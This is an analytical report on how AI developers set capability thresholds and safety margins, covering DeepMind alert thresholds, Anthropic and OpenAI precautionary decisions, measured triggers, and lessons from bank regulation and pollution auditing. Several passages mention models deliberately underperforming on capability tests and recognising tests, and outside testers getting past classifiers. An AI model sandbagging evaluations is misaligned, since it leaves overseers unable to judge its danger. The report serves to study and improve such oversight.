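Google DeepMind has used a form of safety margin since its first framework in 2024. It tests models with "early warning evaluations", which should detect a dangerous capability before a model fully has it. Under *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the company would pause work on a model or add more precise tests if the model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* defined an "alert threshold" to flag models that may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

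That definition covers the allowance for growth. In the worked example it would put the alert at 96, which would be right if the tests were perfect. The company deals with understatement mainly by trying to prevent it, giving models the tools and computing power that attackers would probably use. Version 3.1 also lets the company test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. But the framework doesn't specify how much of the buffer is for random error or for any remaining understatement.

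Google DeepMind sensibly treats automated AI research differently from most other dangers. Its tests for most dangers need to be conservative, because outsiders may work harder than the company does to draw out what a model can do. For automated AI research, it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff, so it may also use evidence of its own progress. If that expectation is right, this capability needs a smaller allowance for under-elicitation. It still needs an allowance for misjudgment, because programmers have been badly wrong about how much AI speeds up their own work.

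The most questionable feature is that the company can change an alert threshold after a model has reached it. Suppose a model in the worked example scores 80, above the trigger of 79.8, and a thorough assessment then puts its true level at 84. The company might conclude that its margin was too wide and raise the trigger to 88. But one reassuring result doesn't remove the reason for the margin, which is that a much more capable model sometimes scores 80. With a trigger of 88, the rule would miss a model with a true level of 96 half the time.

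If the company looked closely only at models that set off an alert, it would find false alarms but not dangerous models that had been cleared, so its margins would keep seeming too wide. Full assessments of a random sample of cleared models would correct this bias.

The 2026 framework has a second kind of early level, the Tracked Capability Level, for biological and similar weapons and for risks from AI research and misalignment. These levels mark the point where a model could do "significant" harm, short of the "severe" harm that defines a critical level. Each is itself a danger level with proportionate safeguards, so it doesn't replace the margin below the critical level. But it makes a late alert less dangerous, because a model that has passed the lower level should already have some safeguards.

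### Margins against unknown hazards

A safety margin works best when people know what could go wrong and roughly how wrong their measurements could be. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that AI companies lack this knowledge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a grave danger, published the essay in a series whose authors speak for themselves rather than for the institute.

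The essay begins with the limits on ordinary accidents. A bridge collapse can't kill a billion people, and the bridge's builders can estimate the worst case. AI developers don't know the worst case. They test for the dangers they can think of, but a model that crosses one threshold may also have crossed others that nobody has listed. The essay points out that engineers used to make up for their ignorance by building pressure vessels with thicker walls and bridges with extra supports. Some of these structures still failed in ways that the designers hadn't considered and that extra strength didn't prevent, such as metal turning brittle or wind making a bridge flutter.

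Collman and colleagues also doubt that a warning will come in time. They object that Google DeepMind's alert thresholds don't allow for tests that miss a capability. Ability might jump between rounds of testing, or a model might deliberately do badly. Deliberate underperformance is especially damaging to the margin in the worked example, because the average understatement of 8 points was measured on models that were trying their best. A model that underperforms on purpose might hide 40 points.

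Some of the essay's criticism is out of date, though its point about unlisted dangers still holds. The essay reviews five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. In its newer document, OpenAI explicitly treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

A defender of margins can reply that the known errors are worth correcting, even if there may be others. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They recommend thresholds with margins adequate for uncertainty about both risks and safeguards, and argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are scarce. The alternative to an imperfect margin is usually no margin, which in the worked example means missing a model at 96 almost every time.

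The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish the chance that a test fails to raise an alert, and the false-alarm rate the companies would accept to reduce that chance. The worked margin provides both figures for one known danger. Collman and colleagues would also accept a rough number for unknown dangers, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe by a route nobody anticipated.

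How much a safety margin can help depends on the share of dangerous models whose danger no test covers. Suppose that share is 5%, and the margin is wide enough to catch 95% of the other dangerous models. The rule then misses 9.75% of all dangerous models. Widening the margin to catch 99% of the others reduces the misses to about 6%, and no margin on the existing tests can reduce them below 5%. If the uncovered share is 50%, the same change only reduces the misses from 52.5% to 50.5%, and the company would do much better to look for new dangers or to limit what any model can do, whatever its score.

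## Rules for inconclusive evidence and measured triggers

A safety margin determines where the trigger lies, but tests may still not show which side of the trigger a model is on. A company needs a default for these cases. It can leave safeguards off until someone shows that the model is dangerous, or apply them until someone rules the danger out.

### One bias under two burdens of proof

On the hacking scale from the earlier worked example, the danger level is 100 and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 5. A company that adds safeguards only when it is 95% confident that a model has reached the danger level waits for a reading of at least 108.2. A company that leaves them off only when it is 95% confident that the model is below that level needs a reading below 91.8. Between those two readings the evidence is inconclusive, so the first company leaves safeguards off and the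 second adds them.

The table shows what happens if the test reads 8 points too low and nobody has noticed.

| | Safeguards only if danger is shown | Safeguards unless danger is ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous model (true level 104), accurate test | missed 80% of the time | missed 1% |
| Dangerous model, test 8 points low | missed 99% | missed 20% |
| Safe model (true level 96), accurate test | false alarm 1% of the time | false alarm 80% |
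| Safe model, test 8 points low | almost no false alarms | false alarm 23% |

A company that waits for proof of danger would usually have missed the dangerous model even with an accurate test. A company that demands proof of safety does far better, but its chance of missing a model exactly at the danger level is 48%, not the 5% it expects, because the unnoticed 8-point bias uses up almost the whole guard band. The bias also reduces false alarms, which makes the rule seem better tuned even though it is less safe. To get back to 5%, the company also has to correct for the bias by lowering its trigger from 91.8 to 83.8.

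The burden of proof also affects how hard a company tries to test well. If the random error doubled, a company that needed proof of danger before adding safeguards would wait for a reading above 116, so poor tests would spare it from adding them. A company that needed proof of safety to go without safeguards would need a reading below 84, so it would have a reason to improve its tests.

### When Anthropic could not rule out danger

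Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without a surprisingly good method of improving it after training. If it could not, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". For biological weapons, that meant applying AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft by non-state attackers.

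In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections, although it had not determined whether the model needed them, according to the company's *Activating ASL3 Protections*. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail, bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's findings that expert testers saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but that the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. The model did about as well as its predecessor on short computational biology tasks.

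The trials were also small. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude without its safeguards. If each group had nine people and the standard deviation of its scores were half its average, a measured doubling would be compatible with a true ratio from about 1.2 to 3.3. That range is too wide to show a large uplift or rule one out.

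Anthropic had started preparing the protections before it needed them. Classifiers checked what users asked and what the model answered, and blocked a narrow range of material on weapons. More than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model, protected it. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

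Anthropic has not determined whether the risk is high. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that after more than nine months and a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that it was. In the rewritten policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, so these provisional protections have in effect become permanent.

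### OpenAI's precautionary rating

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, as having High capability in biology. OpenAI defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its system card, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the company acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product with that rating for biology.

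The rating triggered always-on classifiers, monitoring of the model's reasoning, training to refuse risky requests, and procedures for acting against users who broke the rules. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting before it had proof.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reports that the model scored about as well as earlier ones such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, yet its rating rose to High. Perhaps an agent that can use tools is more dangerous than those tests can show. Or perhaps OpenAI had begun to require less proof of danger, in which case o3 might also have been rated High by the same standard. Anthropic's policy required a precautionary finding when the company couldn't rule out danger, whereas OpenAI's framework left the decision to judgment. OpenAI gave its next major model the same rating,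 in almost the same words, in *GPT-5*.

### Findings on the higher biological threshold

Anthropic now has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and people with basic training. CB-2 covers new weapons, and a model reaches this threshold if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It judged that the model posed no more biological or chemical risk than Claude Mythos 5, and kept the ASL-3 protections. In April it had found that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2 either. Anterola, Ball and colleagues report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that assessors in the Mythos Preview trial judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

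The evidence on earlier models was harder to interpret. In Anthropic's trials with experts, according to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 raised scores on laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that the company had set in advance. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and the results had no confidence intervals. Newer models are also better at recognising tests, so Opus 4.6 may have deliberately underperformed.

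A measured 1.97 does not rule out a true ratio of 2. Anthropic described its case for ruling out CB-2 as "less clear" for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but kept both at the lower level. Presumably it thought its other evidence was strong enough. Still, it was more willing to accept an unclear case at the higher threshold, where it had not yet defined the safeguards, than at the lower one, where the safeguards were ready and it had counted doubt against the model.

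Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the higher capabilities, because finding otherwise would have required the company to slow down or pause. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but pressure like this can bias evaluators in one direction even when they are trying to be accurate.

### From fixed levels to a "strong argument"

Anthropic's policy had been moving away from fixed numbers since 2024. The change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that an early version required a sixfold buffer below each threshold. The company dropped the requirement in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine the right buffer size.

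In February 2026, version 3.0 also dropped the fixed lists of safeguards for future models. Instead, at each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. For CB-1, this argument would probably need evidence that users can't reliably get around the safeguards, and precautions against theft. Anthropic considers fixed lists too rigid when nobody knows which safeguards will work.

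Anthropic (2026) explained the change partly by what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer studies haven't helped much, because more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty weakened the case for action. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that no company could achieve alone.

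The strong argument is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it if competitors do not. On its own, it promises less, including keeping its ASL-3 protections and publishing regular risk reports. It also dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low.

Many critics objected most to that last change. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated it as a question of trust. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that people should have expected big changes in a completely new kind of policy.

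In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say they were rather negative about the policy at first but became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company wouldn't keep.

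*Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* had already criticized the lack of defined risk thresholds, which would let outsiders check whether a company has kept its commitments and make it harder for the company to change its standards later. The new wording makes this problem worse because it doesn't define "strong", and Anthropic itself acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

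The wording also makes a known bias harder to correct. Evaluators who understate risk will tend to find weak arguments strong. A company can lower a numerical trigger to allow for this, but it can't adjust a word like "strong" in the same way. It could instead ask each reviewer for the probability that the argument's conclusion is false, and compare that probability with a lowered trigger.

### Anthropic's test for automated AI research

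Biological attacks are too rare to count, but a company can observe how fast its own models improve. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research uses this. Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

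For an acceleration to count, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. And it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling.

If the effective computing power behind a model normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would make it grow 81-fold, as much as in two normal years. Researchers could become twice as productive without doubling that rate, so staff estimates of their own speed, which have been too high in the past, can't establish whether it has doubled.

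Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that the threshold does not cover cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have halved the rate of progress, but AI doubled it back to the old rate. The threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue rather than accelerate. But if the shortage then ended, progress could suddenly jump to twice the old rate without triggering the threshold beforehand.

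Applying the two conditions still takes a good deal of judgment, because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI, and the word "expect" lets the company rely on a forecast. The company has to find that the rate has doubled or will double, but it only has to find AI's role plausible. This lower standard is sensible, because a company could almost never prove how much of an acceleration AI had caused.

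Measured tests for an earlier version of the threshold soon became too easy. In 2025, that version covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic set test scores below which it would rule out this capability or a lower checkpoint for software engineering. In one checkpoint test, models had to remove near-duplicate entries from a file, and the cutoff was a 20% success rate. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 33% of attempts. Anthropic concluded that the test could no longer validly rule out the capability, and relied on other tests.

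Another was a set of research tasks on which Opus 4 scored 0.355, well below the limit of 0.6. But the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.440, and Anthropic noted that it had mainly tuned the prompts for that model. Under-elicitation may therefore explain part of Opus 4's low score.

Anthropic also asked four of its researchers whether Opus 4 could completely automate a junior researcher's job, and none thought so, against a limit of half. But even if half of all its researchers had thought so, four picked at random would all have said no about 6% of the time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that by February 2026 most of the automated tests had hit their ceilings, and the finding on Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The trigger was meant to be measured, but applying it again depended largely on judgment.

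### Five times the trend for three months

Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that outsiders could calculate. They began by comparing the companies' existing thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's requires double the normal rate of progress, which they take to mean over the course of a year. OpenAI's requires about five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If that means three months, both thresholds amount to one extra year of progress, since a year at double the rate adds one year's worth and three months at five times the rate adds four extra quarters. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", includes no number.

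The proposed trigger is progress at five times the trend or more for at least three months. It measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For a company's newest leading model, with score C₂ and release date t₂, the rate is

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁),

where C₁ and t₁ belong to an earlier leading model from the same company, released at least three months before. The trigger fires if r is at least five times the trend rate.

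Anterola and colleagues applied this to Claude Mythos Preview.

| | Earlier model and score | Later model and score | Days between | Points per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trend | Claude 3 Opus, 122 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 138 | 357 | 16.4 |
| Latest | Claude Opus 4.5, 145 | Claude Mythos Preview, 161 | 134 | 43.6 |

Progress was 2.66 times as fast as the trend, so the trigger did not fire. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to fire it. The scores are slightly imprecise, but even if all four were off by a point in the least favourable direction, the ratio would be only 3.4.

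The rate was nonetheless more than double the trend. Whether such a rate would meet Anthropic's test depends on how long it lasts and what caused it. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5, which was comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in research ability, had not crossed the company's threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

Someone still has to choose the period that defines the trend, the tests in the index, and the computing power each model may use. The period should stay fixed, because otherwise steady acceleration would keep raising the trend and the trigger might never fire.

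Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks have also started rising faster, and whether training compute has jumped. They also point out that faster progress increases other dangers whatever its cause, which would justify ignoring the cause. That would remove the hardest judgment, but a burst of spending on computers could then set off the trigger.

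The trigger's bigger weakness is that it fires late. At five times the trend, a company makes fifteen months of normal progress in the three months before the trigger can fire. The newest model can also speed up research further, but the measured rate covers only the time before that model existed. Anterola and colleagues call the trigger conservative, meaning every company should be willing to accept it as a minimum. A company that wanted a safety margin would need to act at a lower multiple. A company could also avoid the trigger by delaying a release, so outsiders would need to know when it had finished training the model.

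Biology has no comparable measure yet. Anterola and colleagues found no widely accepted test that covers the whole process of making and using a weapon and still leaves room for higher scores. They describe a possible trigger, in which experts would estimate the uplift at each stage and a computer would combine their ranges into many scenarios. The trigger would fire if the uplift at the 90th percentile of these scenarios exceeded a set level, such as a doubling. The increase would have to come from stages that depend on materials and hands-on skill, because AI already helps a lot with the earlier planning.

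That percentile sets the burden of proof. At the 90th percentile, safeguards apply unless the estimates give at least a 90% chance that the uplift is less than double. At the 10th, they would apply only if the estimates gave at least a 90% chance that it was more than double. Writing down the percentile in advance would prevent a company from quietly changing it when a result was awkward. It wouldn't correct a bias in the experts' estimates, which would need a separate allowance.

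### Acting when either trigger fires

A company can use a measured trigger alongside its evaluators' judgment and apply safeguards when either one flags a model as dangerous. Suppose the evaluators miss 40% of dangerous models and give false alarms on 5% of safe ones, while the measured trigger misses 30% and gives false alarms on 10%.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | False alarms on safe models |
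| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgment alone | 40% | 5% |
| Measured trigger alone | 30% | 10% |
| Either one, independent errors | 12% | 14.5% |
| Either one, misses with a shared cause | up to 30% | 14.5% |
| Both required, independent errors | 58% | 0.5% |

If the errors are independent, both triggers miss a dangerous model 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time, and at least one falsely flags a safe model 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5% of the time. But if judgment misses every dangerous model that the measured trigger misses, the combined rule still misses 30% of dangerous models. If judgment misses 70% of those models, the combined rule misses 21%.

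Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous. If the errors are independent, adding judgment to the measured trigger catches 1.8 more dangerous models on average and causes about 4 more false alarms. Adding judgment is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If judgment misses every dangerous model that the trigger misses, the company gets the extra false alarms and catches no additional dangerous models.

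The two triggers can be wrong for the same reason. A tight computing limit lowers the test scores, and a panel that reads them will also underestimate the model. A model that deliberately does badly could distort both the scores and the panel's estimate. The company can reduce the overlap by asking the panel for its estimate before showing it the measured result, and by basing the two triggers on different evidence.

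Either replacing the research staff or doubling the rate of progress is enough to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research. A shortage of computing power could hide an acceleration, but a direct test of whether models can do researchers' work might still reveal the danger.

The acceleration route itself, though, requires both a doubling and a plausible link to automation. If the company overlooked 30% of real cases when it measured the rate and wrongly dismissed AI's role in 20% of the rest, this route would miss 44% of real cases. OpenAI's process can also, in effect, require both a high score and the Safety Advisory Group's agreement, since low scores can end the inquiry and the group can overrule high ones.

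### The costs of caution

When a company has to rule out danger and its models already score at the top of its tests, every new model gets the safeguards, whatever the evaluators judge. That can be a good outcome if the safeguards are cheap. Anthropic found that it could apply ASL-3 at "reasonable costs", which makes its precautionary decision on Opus 4 easy to defend even if the model was below the danger level.

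The classifiers sometimes block legitimate work, and Karnofsky reports that running them took help from many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky is unsure whether this was worth the effort, and worries that the focus on preventing theft of the model led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security. A false alarm can therefore inconvenience users and also reduce safety elsewhere.

A company can limit these costs by requiring less proof for cheap safeguards than for expensive ones. Under the threshold formula C/(C + L), a classifier with C = 1 and L = 99 is worth adding once the true risk reaches 1%, while a pause with C = 25 and L = 75 is worth it only at 25%. If evaluators state one third of the true odds, the triggers would fall to 0.3% and 10%. An estimate of 2% would then trigger the classifier but not the pause.

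OpenAI did something similar with Astra. It tightened its controls when it couldn't rule out Critical capability, and declared the threshold met only after more tests. Anthropic also suggests that it may be sensible to set earlier or more measurable thresholds for automated research, with lighter safeguards.

Expensive safeguards also create pressure to redefine a threshold as models approach it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company had not publicly done so when it released Opus 4 under ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy. Version 3.0 of the policy then removed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher and kept the one for a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic revised the acceleration threshold in April and July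 2026, and the threshold for new biological weapons in May.

Some of these changes had good reasons. The July revision, for example, settled a real ambiguity about what counts as acceleration. But honest learning and pressure to avoid an unwelcome finding would both lead a company to revise its thresholds as models got close to them, so we can't tell from the timing alone which one caused a revision. A company could make its motive clearer by assessing its current model under the old wording, publishing the result, and applying the new wording only from the next model on.

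Karnofsky proposes making the consequences of a finding less drastic so that people can be honest about the risk. This would probably make the findings more accurate. But a threshold is useful only if crossing it changes what the company does. Williams and Freund also doubt that if a company reported unacceptable risk but released the model anyway, the report would provoke the same reaction as a pause.

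## Track records, incentives and outside review

A fixed correction works only while evaluators keep making the same error. If they learn, or if new models surprise them in a different way, the company needs to notice and adjust its trigger. Bank regulators have made such adjustments by formula since the 1990s, and their experience also shows how people change their forecasts once a rule depends on those forecasts.

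### How bank regulators correct risk forecasts

In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes standards for national regulators, let large banks use their own risk models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses. Each day a bank's model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Low forecasts save the bank money, so the committee added a check called the traffic-light test. The bank counts the days out of the last 250 on which it lost more than the forecast. An accurate model should produce two or three such days. The required capital is roughly the forecast times a multiplier, which rises with the count.

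| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current standard | Chance of at least this many if the model is accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% |

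The current standard dates from 2019, and countries have been slow to adopt it. Its multiplier is lower because it applies to a harsher measure of risk, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days in a period of market stress. The penalties have hardly changed in percentage terms. The standard also requires a test of each trading desk, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to switch from its own model to a standard formula.

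The committee based the penalties on the size of the bias. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses exceed the forecast 2% of the time instead of the intended 1%. If losses follow a normal distribution, the 1% level is 2.326 standard deviations from the average and the 2% level is 2.054, so the forecasts need to rise by about 13%, which takes the multiplier from 3 to 3.4. For ten exceptions, the same calculation gives an increase of 33% and a multiplier of 4.

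The multiplier goes up without anyone having to prove why the forecasts were too low. In the yellow zone, a bank can avoid the increase, but it must prove that its model is sound. The rule is somewhat unfair, because an accurate model leaves the green zone in about 11% of years, while a model whose forecasts fail on 2% of days stays in it 44% of the time.

### A traffic light for AI evaluators

An AI company could keep a similar count for its evaluators. They would give probabilities on questions that can be settled within months, such as whether a model will pass a set score on a hacking test by March, whether at least 10 of 50 novices will finish a protocol in a trial already under way, or whether outside testers will get past a classifier within 30 days of release. The company would record each forecast before anyone knew the answer, and someone outside the evaluation team would record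 the result. The EU's Code of Practice already gives its signatories a reason to keep such a record.

Safeguard failures belong on the list because every risk estimate includes a judgment about how well the safeguards work. The ai.rud.is commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a gap in the company's biological and chemical classifiers that lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it. An evaluator who had given such a gap a 2% chance would now have one unexpected failure on record. But a failure nobody finds is recorded as a success, so this part of the count will tend to make the evaluators look more accurate than they are.

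The company should keep separate counts for capability and for practical effect, because forecasters have recently erred in opposite directions on the two. It should also count the predicted events that don't happen. A bank gets no credit under the Basel test for having too few exceptions, so a company that copied the test exactly could never relax a correction its evaluators no longer needed.

### How many judgments it takes

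Evaluators who state a third of the true odds will give a 5% chance to events whose true chance is about 14%. Suppose a company tries to detect this bias by collecting 64 forecasts of 5% and counting how many of the events happen. It would expect about three if the panel is accurate and about nine if it is biased. If the company treats seven or more as a sign of bias, it will wrongly suspect an accurate panel 4% of the time and catch a biased one 81% of the time. With fewer than 64 forecasts, no cutoff keeps the rate of false alarms below 5% and the rate of detection above 80%.

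The next table gives the number of forecasts needed to meet those two standards for the same bias at other levels of risk.

| Stated probability | True probability | Forecasts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 50% | about 25 |
| 5% | 14% | 64 |
| 1% | 3% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 3,000 |

In the bottom three rows, the company needs to expect about nine events from the biased panel. When events are rare, it has to wait much longer for that many. Questions with stated probabilities of 20% to 50% are therefore the quickest way to find a bias, as long as the bias is about the same size there as at 5%, which it may not be.

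All these figures assume that the events are independent. The events in AI forecasts often aren't, because one surprise about the pace of progress can settle several questions at once. If the questions come in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the company needs 1.9 times as many questions, or about 120 instead of 64. A panel that resolved 25 questions a year would take almost five years to reach that number, and by then the models would be very different from the ones at the start.

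With 64 independent forecasts, the company could publish a schedule like this invented one, for a danger level of 10%.

| Events among 64 forecasts of 5% | Chance if the true rate is 5% | Chance if the true rate is 14% | Trigger on stated risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–6 | 96% | 19% | 10% |
| 7–9 | 4% | 40% | 5.3% |
| 10 or more | 0.1% | 41% | 3.6% |

The middle row assumes that evaluators state half the true odds and the last row that they state a third.

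A company that can't wait for 64 results could adjust its trigger a little after each one. If it thinks the panel is either accurate or biased by a factor of three, each event that happens after a 5% forecast multiplies the odds of bias by 0.14/0.05, or 2.8. Each event that doesn't happen multiplies them by 0.86/0.95, or 0.905, so about ten non-events cancel one event. Suppose the company starts at even odds and the danger level is 10%. The trigger with the lowest expected loss is then 5.4%. If 3 of the first 20 events happen, the odds of bias rise to four to one and the trigger falls to 4.1%. Adjusting after each result uses scarce evidence better than a schedule with three zones, but it depends more on the starting assumption and would be harder for outsiders to follow.

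### Why a good record may not extend to catastrophes

Testing evaluators on 3,000 forecasts of a catastrophe, each at a stated risk of 0.1% a year, would require watching 3,000 models for a year each, and about nine catastrophes would occur. The company has to assume instead that evaluators who do well on measurable questions will also do well at forecasting catastrophes. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy had almost no link to people's estimates of long-term risk, so the tournament does not support that assumption.

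The banks' experience is discouraging too. Some had few exceptions for years and then far more than ten in 2007 or 2008, because their models were based on data from calm markets. Evaluators likewise can learn little from a hacking score or a laboratory trial about whether a capable group will decide to attack, or whether several safeguards will fail together. Those are judgments about rare human behaviour, and evaluators get almost no feedback on them.

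### When the rule changes the forecasts

This report has so far assumed that evaluators' mistakes are honest. Once capital, pay or a product launch depends on a number, people also have a reason to move it, and they will tend to move it in the direction the rule rewards.

The traffic-light test penalizes banks for exceptions, and some banks responded by overstating their risk. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at large Canadian banks. Accurate forecasts would have produced 74 exceptions, but the banks had only two. Part of the overstatement probably came from how the banks added up risks across different businesses, but Pérignon and colleagues also blamed extreme caution.

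A score that penalises errors in both directions gives evaluators no such reason to exaggerate. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q and the evaluator states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Lower is better, so the evaluator does best by stating q. But the reward for honesty is small. Someone who believes the risk is 14% and reports 4% adds only 0.01 to their expected score, and even a slight hope of getting the model released on time could outweigh that.

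### The Gujarat auditors

The best evidence that paid evaluators skew their findings towards a limit comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

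The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They changed the auditors' incentives in a randomly chosen half. The regulator assigned these auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories, a step called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

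Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just under the limit. About 73% of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over a pollution limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful at the factories with the new rules, which makes incentives a much better explanation for the difference than skill or character. The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

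The researchers changed several things together, so nobody can tell how much random assignment would have achieved without back-checks. The back-checks also depended on engineers being able to return to a chimney and measure it again. An AI company can repeat a hacking test, but nobody can re-measure the chance of a biological attack.

The clustering suggests a simple check for AI assessments. Honest estimates should fall just above a trigger about as often as just below it. If ten assessments come out within 10% of their triggers and nine are on the low side, a split at least that favourable would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The check doesn't require knowing the true risk, but the trigger must be correct and the reader must know which results the company left out.

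### How evaluators can cancel a published correction

Evaluators who know how their estimates will be corrected can report a number just below the trigger. Suppose the danger level is 10% and the company has lowered the trigger to 3.6% because its panel states a third of the true odds. The panel would normally put a model with a true risk of 15% at 5.6%, which sets off the trigger, but evaluators who want to avoid that can report 3.5%. If later results reveal the change, the company finds that the panel now divides the odds by about 4.9 and lowers the trigger to 2.2%. The evaluators then report 2.1% on the next such model, and the company lowers the trigger to 1.3%. Each correction is based on the previous assessment, so it is too small for the next one.

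This correction also hurts honest evaluators. If the company triples everyone's odds because most people understate the risk, it reads an honest report of 5% as 14%, and a model that is well under the danger level gets safeguards. The easiest way for the honest evaluator to make the company act on the right number is to start understating too.

Scores on forecasts of benchmark dates wouldn't catch this kind of bias, because evaluators gain little by shading those forecasts. An evaluator could forecast the dates very well and still shade the judgment that decides a release. To detect such shading, the company needs to recheck the threshold judgments themselves. For example, once the first team has finished, the company could pick a random fifth of assessments and have a second team with no stake in the release repeat the elicitation and the risk estimate. A false report would then be worthwhile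 only if the penalty for discovery were less than five times the gain.

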